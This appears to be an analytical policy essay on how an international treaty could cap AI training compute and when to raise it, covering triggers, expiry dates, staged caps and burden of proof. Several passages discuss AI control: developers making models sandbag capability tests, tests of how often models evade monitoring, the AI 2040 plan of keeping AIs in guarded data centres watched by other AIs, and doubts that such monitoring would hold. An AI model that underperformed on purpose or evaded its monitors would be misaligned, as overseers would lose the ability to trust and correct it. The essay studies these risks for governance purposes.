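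| Prevent misuse | Defences are urgent, and limits on stronger models matter more |
| Prevent loss of control | More states need to join, and the cap should stay |
| Prevent concentration of power | The original worry has eased, so relaxation is reasonable |

UK AISI's hacking figures show that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones has shortened from the six to ten months found in its earlier tests. An exporter could conclude that controls on closed models have lost much of their value. The Decoder reports that AISI instead concludes that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Both conclusions are sensible, so agreeing on the measurement would not settle the argument over controls.

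A treaty therefore has to state in advance whether wider diffusion counts for or against raising the cap. If it says only that the parties will "take account of" diffusion, a government that wants to raise the cap and one that wants to keep it can both cite the same figure. For a treaty concerned mainly with loss of control, diffusion seems a weak reason to relax restrictions, because a dangerous model does not become safer when more countries have it. At most, the parties might allow themselves to match what outsiders already have, so that states that accepted limits do not fall behind those that refused.

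### Ways to manipulate the measurement

A developer can easily make a strong model look weak by training it to fail certain tasks or by submitting an older version for testing. Faking high scores on tasks the model has never seen is much harder, so a condition that depends on high scores is more robust than one that depends on low scores. If a clause lifted the cap once rivals had fallen far enough behind, they would have a reason to hide their progress, and inspectors might not detect it.

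Unreleased models cause a similar error, even when nobody cheats on tests. Epoch and CAISI mostly compare released models, but companies use new models internally first. If American developers held each model back for three more months while Chinese developers released theirs as before, the measured lag would shrink by about three months, even though neither side was developing models any faster.

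Training to the benchmark, by contrast, inflates scores. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which is not public. CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results for DeepSeek V4, which prevents evaluators from picking convenient ones. China is unlikely to accept secret tests written by an American agency, but each side could write half of the tasks and deposit them, sealed, before the models arrive. Test conditions would need the same care, since CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai recommends.

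If the cap rose whenever an open-weight model reached some score, a single company could raise it for everybody by releasing one model, and nobody could take the model back. The exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule had this weakness. The company would give up a valuable product, but a firm that sells chips or cloud computing might think the trade worthwhile. A treaty can reduce the incentive by ignoring models that come from its own parties. That rule is difficult to apply because a model from outside the treaty may owe much of its ability to distillation, which means training on the outputs of another model, in this case one from inside. The Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) needed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents to trace the practice in China.

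### A trigger with two measures

The following clause is invented. It combines test scores with computing capacity because a state with high scores and large capacity can probably train frontier models itself, and because a single form of cheating is unlikely to distort both measures.

> Each quarter the Inspectorate counts the states outside this treaty that have both a developer with a model scoring at least 160 on the sealed tests and data centres holding at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. If it counts two or more in three of four consecutive quarters, the Council has 180 days to bring them into the treaty. If two or more are still outside after that, the cap rises only far enough for the parties to match the weakest of those states' best models. A model does not count if a party, or a company based in one, supplied its weights or the outputs used to train it.

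The 180-day period is modeled on the American law on foreign availability, under which the government also tried to cut off the foreign supply before lifting a control. The words "and no further" prevent the parties from using outsiders' progress as an excuse to overtake them.

Requiring both measures reduces false alarms. If each wrongly passed 10% of the time, independently of the other, both would wrongly pass in 1% of quarters. If errors were also independent from quarter to quarter, both would wrongly pass in at least three quarters out of four only about 4 times in a million. That figure is too low, because a badly designed test will probably make the same mistake every quarter. Waiting a year wouldn't help much in that case, but the second measure would still cut the risk from 10% to 1%.

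The same strictness can delay a justified increase. If diffusion is real and each measure detects it 90% of the time, both pass in 81% of quarters. A rule that required both to pass in all four quarters would be met in the first year only 43% of the time, compared with 83% for a rule that required three of the four.

The number of states required is likely to be the most disputed part of the clause. The six firms at GPT-5's level in May were all in the United States and China, so if both countries joined, the clause would probably not take effect for some time. If China stayed out, it would count as only one state, and the cap would remain in place while the parties' strongest competitor kept developing its AI. Lowering the number to one would prevent this, but it would also let China raise everyone's cap by refusing to sign.

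The clause also depends on models that the Inspectorate can obtain. States outside the treaty need not submit their models, so inspectors could test only what those states' developers publish or sell. A strong secret model in one of those states would not trigger the increase, so the parties would need a right of withdrawal as a last resort. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the parties would want time to stay ahead of a newcomer that had just acquired the chips.

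## Should restrictions simply expire on a date?

Conditions based on alignment, risk, verification or capability diffusion require measurements that rivals will accept. A fixed expiry date avoids this difficulty. If a compute cap expired five years after signing, American and Chinese officials could disagree about every experiment in the meantime and still know when the cap would end.

### What a date offers

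Finke adds that fixed terms are easy to adopt, and suggests one as a stopgap while the parties work out a better condition. The term would end with a conference where the parties would vote on an extension.

An expiry date also prevents the usual stalling tactic of finding every supervision scheme inadequate, which governments used to prolong the whaling moratorium. It would also assure China that a halt would not keep it in second place indefinitely. But the drafters have to start the countdown with an event that is sure to happen, unlike commercial seabed mining, which starts the countdown in Article 155 of the Law of the Sea convention.

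### What a date ignores

Five years of research might produce reliable alignment methods or very little, and the cap would end either way. How much people learn depends on how they use the time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which requires scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, in which its promises and dangers become clearer while its scale stays fixed. They prove that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the technology may grow. It is also the only such rule that a regulator would not later want to abandon. An expiry date instead holds the technology at one level for years and then removes the limit all at once.

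The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab that moves computing power from customers to safety research early on. In one version of the model, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered that chance by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, but they suggest that a treaty should specify what developers do while it is in force as well as how long it lasts.

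Finke warns that developers could also spend the agreement's term preparing for a burst of development at its end, if they were confident that nobody would renew it. They would know when to lobby, too, since every government would be deciding on renewal at the same time.

The burst could be very large. A cap on training runs does not stop companies from buying chips to serve customers, and the record capacity of a single data centre has recently doubled every seven months. If that continued for five years, the largest site would have about 380 times today's capacity. With SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the baseline, a three-month run at that future site could use more than a thousand times the compute allowed by a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, before counting gains from better algorithms. Power shortages may well slow growth, but even a tenth of that capacity would allow a run more than a hundred times the old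 cap.

### What governments did as deadlines approached

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. It was to last until at least the end of 1936, and a party that wanted to end it then had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Its navy had already begun designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, although the treaty limit was 35,000. Britain had wanted to keep naval limits, but it laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. Both British ships kept roughly to the old size limit, but Britain had obviously planned for the date as well.

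The American and Russian governments have tended to act on nuclear treaty deadlines only at the last moment. START expired on 5 December 2009 with no successor in force, and treaty inspections stopped for fourteen months. The head of US Strategic Command warned Congress that without a new treaty the United States would have "no insight" into Russian forces, as Liang and Kimball recount in *New START on the Brink* (2026).

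New START took effect in February 2011 for ten years, with one possible extension of five. In 2020 the first Trump administration balked at extending it and tried to bring China into the talks. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed on the extension two days before the treaty would have lapsed. Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023, and in September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits informally for one more year. The offer's weakness, according to *Life after New START*, was that it included no verification. Trump wanted a better treaty and had said, "If it expires, it expires" (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply to Putin's offer.

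The expiry also left both countries free to deploy warheads they had in storage, because New START had limited deployed warheads to 1,550 but set no limit on stored ones. The day after the treaty expired, a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, pointed out that the United States retained "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, warned that Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States could.

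To keep either side from holding a large reserve, New START let each deploy 700 launchers and bombers but own no more than 800. An AI treaty could limit how many chips a company owns as well as the size of its training runs. That would be more burdensome than limiting spare launchers, because the company also needs those chips to serve customers. Inspectors would also have more to check.

So far the end of New START has not set off an open arms race. Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. But the treaty's information-sharing and regular channel for dialogue, which would have made restraint easier to trust, also ended, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out. On 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds yet for early nuclear talks, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026).

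The Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995. The treaty required a conference to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, so letting it lapse that year was not an option. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. In return, states without nuclear weapons obtained stronger five-yearly reviews, a goal of completing a test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

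Negotiators completed the test ban in 1996, but it is still not in force, and no such zone exists in the Middle East. The deadline gave the states that accepted these promises bargaining power they could use only once, because they can no longer threaten to withhold an extension. Chatham House warned in *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) that the loss of New START could deepen the divide between these states and the nuclear powers.

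New START would end unless both governments acted, whereas the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could decide only how long it would continue. Finke's proposal is closer to New START, because the AI agreement would end after five years. If the parties could not agree on conditions for relaxing the limits, they could agree to extend it by two years or terminate it. A government could therefore end the cap by refusing to agree.

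### Waiting periods for new models

Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on self-improvement is a much shorter time restriction that would apply separately to each new model. A company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to make future models more capable for a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental. Safety and security staff may use the model during the wait, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

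The wait gives people some time to examine an AI model before it helps build its successor. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time the world would gain overall. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 60–90-day wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
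|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence | 126 days (60-day wait) | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland makes the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delays can still exceed a single waiting period because a late model also delays the models it helps to build.

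Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI would probably automate AI research fully in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. A two-month delay might therefore move that point from September to November of that year. Amodei had argued in September 2026 that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time.

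Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, six waits of 14 days add 84 days. This assumes that nobody makes progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that even Häggström's estimate was too high.

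Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Amodei replies in effect that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Their disagreement depends largely on whether other developers would follow Anthropic or overtake it, and the modelled delays cannot settle that.

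Lifland is less critical, calling the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice, but recommends waiting more than 90 days. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Amodei's proposal would let a qualified agency increase the waiting period "substantially", but the passage that sets it out doesn't mention shortening the wait. Each model's wait ends on a date, but the rule itself has no clear end. An agency could extend the wait from 90 days to two years without applying any test, and a developer with excellent safety results would have no stated way to earn a shorter one. Congress could fix this by requiring the agency to publish each year its reasons for the current length and the evidence that would justify reducing it.

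### Combining a date with a condition

Drafters can also combine a date with a test. For example, the date could be five years after signing, and the test could be the hypothetical limit on how often models evade monitoring.

| Rule for raising the cap | Test passed in year 3 | Test passed in year 8 | Test never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or test, whichever comes first | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 5 |
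| Date or test, whichever comes last | Year 5 | Year 8 | Never |
| Burden of proof shifts in year 5 | Year 3 | Year 5, unless opponents prove the danger | Year 5, unless opponents prove the danger |

If restrictions end on a set date or when a developer passes the test, whichever comes first, developers have a reason to work on safety only when they expect to pass before the date. With a date in year five, a company that expects to pass in year three can gain two years by working on safety, but one that expects to need eight years gains nothing and might do better to spend the money on chips for year five. The incentive disappears when safety is hardest to achieve. The Iran agreement used this rule for its second stage. A government that wants to keep the cap cannot prolong it past year five by disputing the evidence, but it has a strong reason to press for an extension before then.

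Anthropic has applied the opposite rule to its next model. It postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic will judge its own progress in January, and it will also have to satisfy its investors then.

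If a treaty allowed the increase only once the date had arrived and the test had been passed, developers would gain nothing by rushing a weak safety case through early, but they would still want to be ready on the date. After year five, only the test would matter, so a government that disputed the results could delay the increase for as long as it could have without a date.

Shifting the burden of proof changes what that government has to do. Until year five, the parties that want a higher cap must show that larger models are safe enough. After that, the cap rises unless its defenders show that the danger remains, so they need to spend those five years gathering evidence. Of the three rules, this one seems the most promising for a small increase that people could stop or reverse. Using it to end the cap altogether would be reckless, because a failure to prove danger may only mean that nobody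 knows how to test for it.

The shift also gives developers a reason to avoid learning about dangers as the date approaches, or to hide what they have learned. A treaty could pause the countdown while a party denies inspectors access to its models. The pause should apply only to that party, because otherwise any state could hold everyone back by refusing inspections.

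## How could a compute cap be raised in stages?

Graded experiments and a shifting burden of proof could each support a small increase in a compute cap, but not its removal. A treaty could therefore set a series of rising caps in advance and let the parties move up one stage at a time. Each stage needs a new cap, a condition for reaching it, a period in which inspectors observe the models trained under it, and a rule for returning to a lower cap.

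Small steps lower the stakes of each decision, because a mistake permits models only slightly stronger than the ones inspectors already know. They also produce evidence for the next decision, because inspectors can study models trained at each new cap before it is raised again. But smaller steps take longer overall if each one needs a year of observation. Raising a cap a thousandfold would take three years in tenfold steps and seven years in threefold steps.

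Raising the cap in stages may also be easier for the trailing country to accept than a freeze. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* points out that a slowdown doesn't require Chinese firms to concede the race, and that either side can speed up again if the other defects.

### Why a constant cap already relaxes the limit

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a constant cap allows 3⁵ = 243 times as much effective compute after five years. To limit growth in effective compute to 1.5 times a year, the parties would have to halve the cap each year (1.5/3 = 0.5). A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after five years.

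The rate of improvement is uncertain. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency rises 2.8-fold each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. An estimate from late 2025 is about 3.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute over five years under a constant cap | Yearly cut in the cap that holds growth to 1.5 times |
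|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 19 times | 17% |
| 2.8 times | 172 times | 46% |
| 3 times | 243 times | 50% |
| 3.5 times | 525 times | 57% |
| 5.3 times | About 4,200 times | 72% |
| 12.25 times | About 276,000 times | 88% |

The last row is hypothetical and assumes that AI-assisted research achieves two years of progress, at 3.5 times a year, in one year. Some researchers think that most efficiency gains depend on scale and appear fully only in very large training runs. If they are right, a cap would also slow algorithmic progress, and the true figures might be lower.

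A constant cap still greatly slows the growth of effective compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggested that leading labs might increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold with one. The cap removes about 60% of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

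But the drift can make a step much larger than it looks. The invented clause raises a cap from 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP after two yearly rounds of tests. If the rounds take two years and efficiency triples each year, the new cap permits 27 times the effective compute allowed at signing. Raising the cap accounts for only a factor of 3, and the efficiency gains account for the other factor of 9.

The parties could limit algorithmic research too, as MIRI's draft does, or write the cap in effective compute and let the Inspectorate convert it into FLOP every year. To convert it, inspectors would need to know how good the best algorithms are, which companies keep secret. Errors also accumulate, so if inspectors assume that algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient each year when the real figure is 3.5, the cap will be three times too loose after five years.

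### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed staged plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It is a story that runs to 2040, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Both governments put nearly all AI chips in data centres that the other can monitor. Companies have to publish all their AI research, and dozens of them catch up with the frontier.

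The plan's main limit is on what AI can do. Both governments raise it at the same time and by the same amount. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives the reasoning behind each stage.

| Time in the story | What the deal permits | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| From 2029 | Running existing models, while new training stops | Monitoring in place and rules agreed |
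| Early 2030s | Training below a ceiling that rises in steps | Joint decisions by the governments |
| About 2035 | AI at the level of top human experts, then a near-total pause in capability | People are "very certain" that these AIs are fully aligned |
| 2040 | AIs get the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons | The AIs judge that they can align superintelligence |

During the pause, the safety case rests mainly on control: the AIs are kept in guarded data centres that they couldn't leave even if they wanted to. Other AIs watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence. Meanwhile, the AIs work on alignment. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the scenario has a standard procedure for training an AI to be honest by 2038.

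Building superintelligence becomes permissible in 2040 because AIs that people already trust are satisfied that they know how to align something much smarter than themselves. The date itself is not a condition. Alexander explains that the AIs start soon after the handover only for "narrative flow", and that if they asked for more time, even until 2100, people should give it to them.

That makes safety depend almost entirely on the handover. If people are wrong that the expert-level AIs are aligned, misaligned AIs will decide whether superintelligence is safe, and people will already have given up much of their power to overrule them. Yet the test for the handover is being "very certain", with no threshold or named judge. The earlier steps are no more exact. *total research transparency would be nice* explains that the parties arrive at the rules by seeing each other's research and negotiating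 over whatever worries them. This vagueness is understandable in a story about how things could go well, but a treaty would need more exact conditions, because two governments that want different things can both claim to be uncertain.

The plan also has a time limit. Alexander expects treaties to decay, citing New START and the Iran agreement as examples. The group estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let a university train dangerous AI. As a result, by the late 2030s the governments would be under pressure to conclude that alignment is adequate.

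### Caps on the share of compute

A treaty could instead limit the share of its compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, and adjust that limit over time. In Dean and Larsen's example, cutting this share from 64% to 19% raises the share for serving customers to 51% and leaves more for safeguards and other research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of recursive self-improvement, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

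A cap set as a fixed share of a company's compute loosens by itself, much like a cap set at a fixed number of FLOP. Lowering the share used for research from 64% to 15% cuts research compute to less than a quarter. If the company's total compute then doubled every seven months, as the record capacity of a single site has, its research compute would return to the old level within fifteen months. To prevent this, the permitted share would have to halve every seven months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total amount of research compute, which avoids the problem.

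Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose a sequence that starts with crude rules and ends with subtle ones:

1. The government temporarily stops companies from improving frontier models.
2. Companies resume, but must spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Alternatively, they may use only models at least nine months old for AI research.
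3. Independent assessors estimate the danger that each company poses, and the government sets a maximum, for example a 1% existential risk per month.

In the second stage, officials would measure the capability of frontier models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares in response. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies secretly spent all of it on capabilities, and rise to 25% once the publication rules worked. Phasing in the rules this way seems sensible for any untried measure.

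The same group sees a serious weakness in fixed shares. Most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak, but time is most valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help with alignment research. A treaty could correct for this by making the later steps smaller or the observation periods longer.

### An example ladder

The ladder below is a hypothetical example. Its caps are in effective compute, based on the efficiency of algorithms when the agreement is signed, and its tests come from the earlier discussion of alignment and verification. The last column assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that the parties move up as fast as the rules allow.

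| Level | Effective cap | Condition for reaching it | Minimum stay | Cap in actual FLOP on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁷ | The treaty takes effect | 1 year | 10²⁷ |
| Step 1 | 3 × 10²⁷ | Inspectors detect 45 of 46 planted violations | 1 year | 10²⁷ |
| Step 2 | 9 × 10²⁷ | Auditors find 19 of 20 flaws planted in models trained at step 1 | 2 years | 10²⁷ |
| Step 3 | 27 × 10²⁷ | Inspectors' written predictions about step 2 models prove correct in two yearly rounds | No automatic increase | 3 × 10²⁶ |
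| Step 4 | Not fixed in advance | All parties make a new agreement | Not fixed | Not fixed |

The effective cap rises 27-fold in four years, but the cap in actual FLOP never rises. If the parties approve a step on time, developers keep the same FLOP cap, except at step 2, where the minimum stay is two years and the FLOP cap has to fall. If the parties refuse a step, they must cut the FLOP cap by two-thirds within a year to hold the effective cap constant. A cap written in plain FLOP therefore loosens by default, which its drafters may not notice.

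The first and second conditions test the inspectors and the auditors, respectively, so both must prove reliable on weaker models before the cap allows stronger ones. The third tests whether anyone can predict how a stronger model will behave. Step 4 has no test because nobody can yet write a good one for models that might resist shutdown.

The ladder also needs a clause for going down:

> If the Inspectorate finds that a condition for the current level no longer holds, the effective cap returns to the previous level within 30 days. Developers stop using models trained above that level, except for tests. The lower cap stays until the Council votes to raise it. Any party may also impose the lower cap for 90 days, once in any twelve months, while the Inspectorate investigates.

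The second sentence matters because lowering the training cap does nothing about models that already exist. That sentence would be useless against a model whose weights anyone can download, so developers should not publish the weights of models trained at a level the parties may still want to reverse. The right to impose a 90-day reduction follows the Iran snapback in that no rival can veto it. A government could abuse this right to annoy a competitor, but only for a quarter of the year.

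Warnings could also come from inside a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a project report whenever its compute passes set thresholds, and that both technical staff and leaders be able to call an emergency pause. Inspectors who receive these reports could stop a training run before the model is finished.

### Danger between the steps

Raising a compute cap in stages works only if problems appear while the increase can still be reversed. Capability might instead jump within a single stage, since a threefold increase is an arbitrary step size.

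A jump could also come from a new algorithm that made training, say, ten times more efficient, which would carry developers more than two steps up the example ladder before the Inspectorate had recalculated anything. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argues that published research will probably lead to superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A does nothing to stop it. The second claim is overstated, since the governments in the scenario can ban particular algorithms and try to get most of their progress from larger training runs. However, people would still know how a banned algorithm works.

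A commenter on Mowshowitz's post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that the long pause is possible, because they expect millions of expert-level AIs to produce superintelligence within a few years regardless of the ceiling. The AI Futures Project would presumably answer that monitors can see what the AIs are working on. That would work only if millions of expert-level AIs could not defeat the monitoring, which nobody can test beforehand.

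### Whether anyone would step back down

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan's stages make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous, which seems to me the most damaging objection. While the deal holds back software, the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

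*Plan A by AI 2040* gives a US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for 2032. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could together perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight minutes.

The scenario's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its in Canada, so that each government can destroy the other's. Each side's chips also stop working unless they keep receiving permission from the rival. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence discourages each side from striking, but this safeguard requires each side to be willing to strike when the other cheats. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. By then, the factories and robots that could rebuild the chips would have to be destroyed too, which means most of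 the economy.

*Plan A by AI 2040* replies that even a faster explosion might be less dangerous in 2035 than in 2029, because people would know more about alignment. This is possible, but waiting helps only if the extra knowledge arrives faster than the extra chips. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years of none followed by a sudden jump. If steady progress would be much better, a treaty shouldn't let unused capacity build up behind a cap.

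Forethought would relax the limits on software first and hold back the construction of chips and data centres. It argues that the parties could easily add hardware later, whereas nobody will want to demolish hardware that already exists. A contributor to *AI 2040* also favours restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Forethought's argument is weaker than it looks, because algorithms are even harder to take back than data centres, and secret projects could use them, as Forethought concedes. I would still give the argument some weight, because the owners of existing chips will fight to use them.

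Lowering the cap costs a company less if it can reallocate compute instead of switching it off. It can sell the freed capacity to customers, and may even earn more for a while. A government could plausibly enforce this on its own industry, but would be much less likely to manage it with an order to destroy data centres. The chips remain, however, so reallocation makes small reversals easier but doesn't remove the danger if the whole deal collapses.

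### An industry that grows with each step

Each increase in the cap gives developers stronger products, more revenue and more reason to lobby for the next increase. Forethought cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against controls on its chips. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to pressure risk assessors to call their models safe, and think it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure.

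Fixing the conditions at signing would help, since the industry will never be smaller under the treaty than it is then. The parties could also require a larger majority to weaken a condition than to confirm that somebody has met it. They could forbid companies to start building for the next level until the current observation period ends, so that a refusal doesn't leave expensive data centres idle. This rule would slow legitimate growth and annoy investors, but without it a company could spend $100 billion in advance and then argue that a refusal would do too much harm.

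## Who should have to prove that the restrictions can end?

When the parties to a treaty consider raising a compute cap, the evidence will often be too weak to show whether stronger models are safe. The outcome then depends on the treaty's rules of proof. These rules, which people tend to discuss as a single "burden of proof", must specify who has to produce the evidence (the burden), how strong it must be (the standard), and what happens to the cap if it is inconclusive (the default).

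### How the default can decide the outcome

Suppose, as in the invented clause, that the cap may rise if models evade their monitoring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. Developers must pay for 5,000 trials, and proof means 95% confidence. A model exactly at the limit would evade monitoring about five times. One evasion or none would prove that the true rate is below the limit, and ten or more would prove that it is above. Two to nine evasions would prove neither, so whether the cap could rise would depend on the default.

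| True evasion rate | Chance that the cap rises if the default is "stays" | Chance that the cap rises if the default is "rises" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (half the limit) | 29% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 500 (twice the limit) | Under 1% | 46% |

The default affects whether the cap is raised, even if the burden and the standard stay the same. If the default is to keep the cap, it will usually stay in place even when models are twice as safe as the treaty requires. When models are twice as dangerous as the treaty allows, the cap will still be raised almost half the time if that is the default.

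Much of the public argument about pausing AI is about this default. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and adds, in a passage quoted by Lifland, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". On that view, development continues while the evidence is unclear. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people "know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely", so he treats unclear evidence as a reason to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also puts the burden on the builders, who he says need "a damn good reason" to continue with something that might kill everyone.

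A pause by a single company could instead end by default. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a plan in which one lab stops training frontier models but resumes if its pause does not lead others to pause. Irving also warns that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do. A deadline would remove some of the ambiguity. For instance, the lab could announce that it would resume after 90 days unless two named competitors had also paused.

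### The cost of another year

Choosing a default means deciding which mistake would be worse. Another year of restriction is worthwhile as long as

reduction in catastrophe risk × loss from a catastrophe > benefits forgone that year.

We can compare the harms of delay and catastrophe by counting deaths. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. We can assume, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it existed, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people.

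| | Fast safety progress | Slow safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if developers build it now | 10% | 10% |
| Risk if they build it in a year | 8% | 9.9% |
| Expected deaths avoided by waiting | 160 million | 8 million |
| Deaths during the wait | 62 million | 62 million |
| Better choice | Wait | Build |

The present risk is 10% in both columns. Waiting is worthwhile if a year of research lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, so two governments can agree on how dangerous superintelligence is and still disagree about the cap if they expect different progress from research.

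The answer also depends on how large the benefits are. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, waiting would be better even with slow progress. Models below the cap may supply some of the medical benefit anyway, and only the rest should count against the restriction.

The case for waiting is much stronger if future generations count, because they would lose everything through extinction and very little through a year's delay. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which waiting is right as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe transition exceeds the yearly risk from other dangers. If slow progress raises that chance from 90% to 90.1% in a year, it grows by 0.11%. Waiting would then still be right if wars, pandemics and everything else together had a 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) chance of ending civilisation each year.

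If research has stalled, waiting another year postpones the risk without reducing it, so the left side of the rule is zero however terrible the catastrophe would be. That doesn't mean building superintelligence is worth the risk, because governments would still have to compare building it with never building it.

They also shouldn't apply the rule to one year at a time. Suppose the risk stays at 10% for five years and falls to 2% in the sixth. Waiting all six years causes 372 million deaths and prevents 640 million, but a government that looked only one year ahead would have stopped waiting at the start. Supporters of the cap should therefore be allowed to point to research that hasn't produced results yet. They should also have to give dates by which they expect results, since a distant breakthrough is easy to promise.

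### Bostrom's optimal delays

Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left, so building it would raise their life expectancy unless the risk of extinction exceeded 97%. If people gained only 20 years, that limit would fall to 33%.

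When Bostrom adds the option of waiting to his model, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast or very slow safety progress favours an early launch, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe and slow progress makes waiting pointless. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

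These models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. They use an annual death rate of 1 in 40, which is over three times the present rate based on Bostrom's own figure for daily deaths. Most people alive are young and would survive a delay of a few years.

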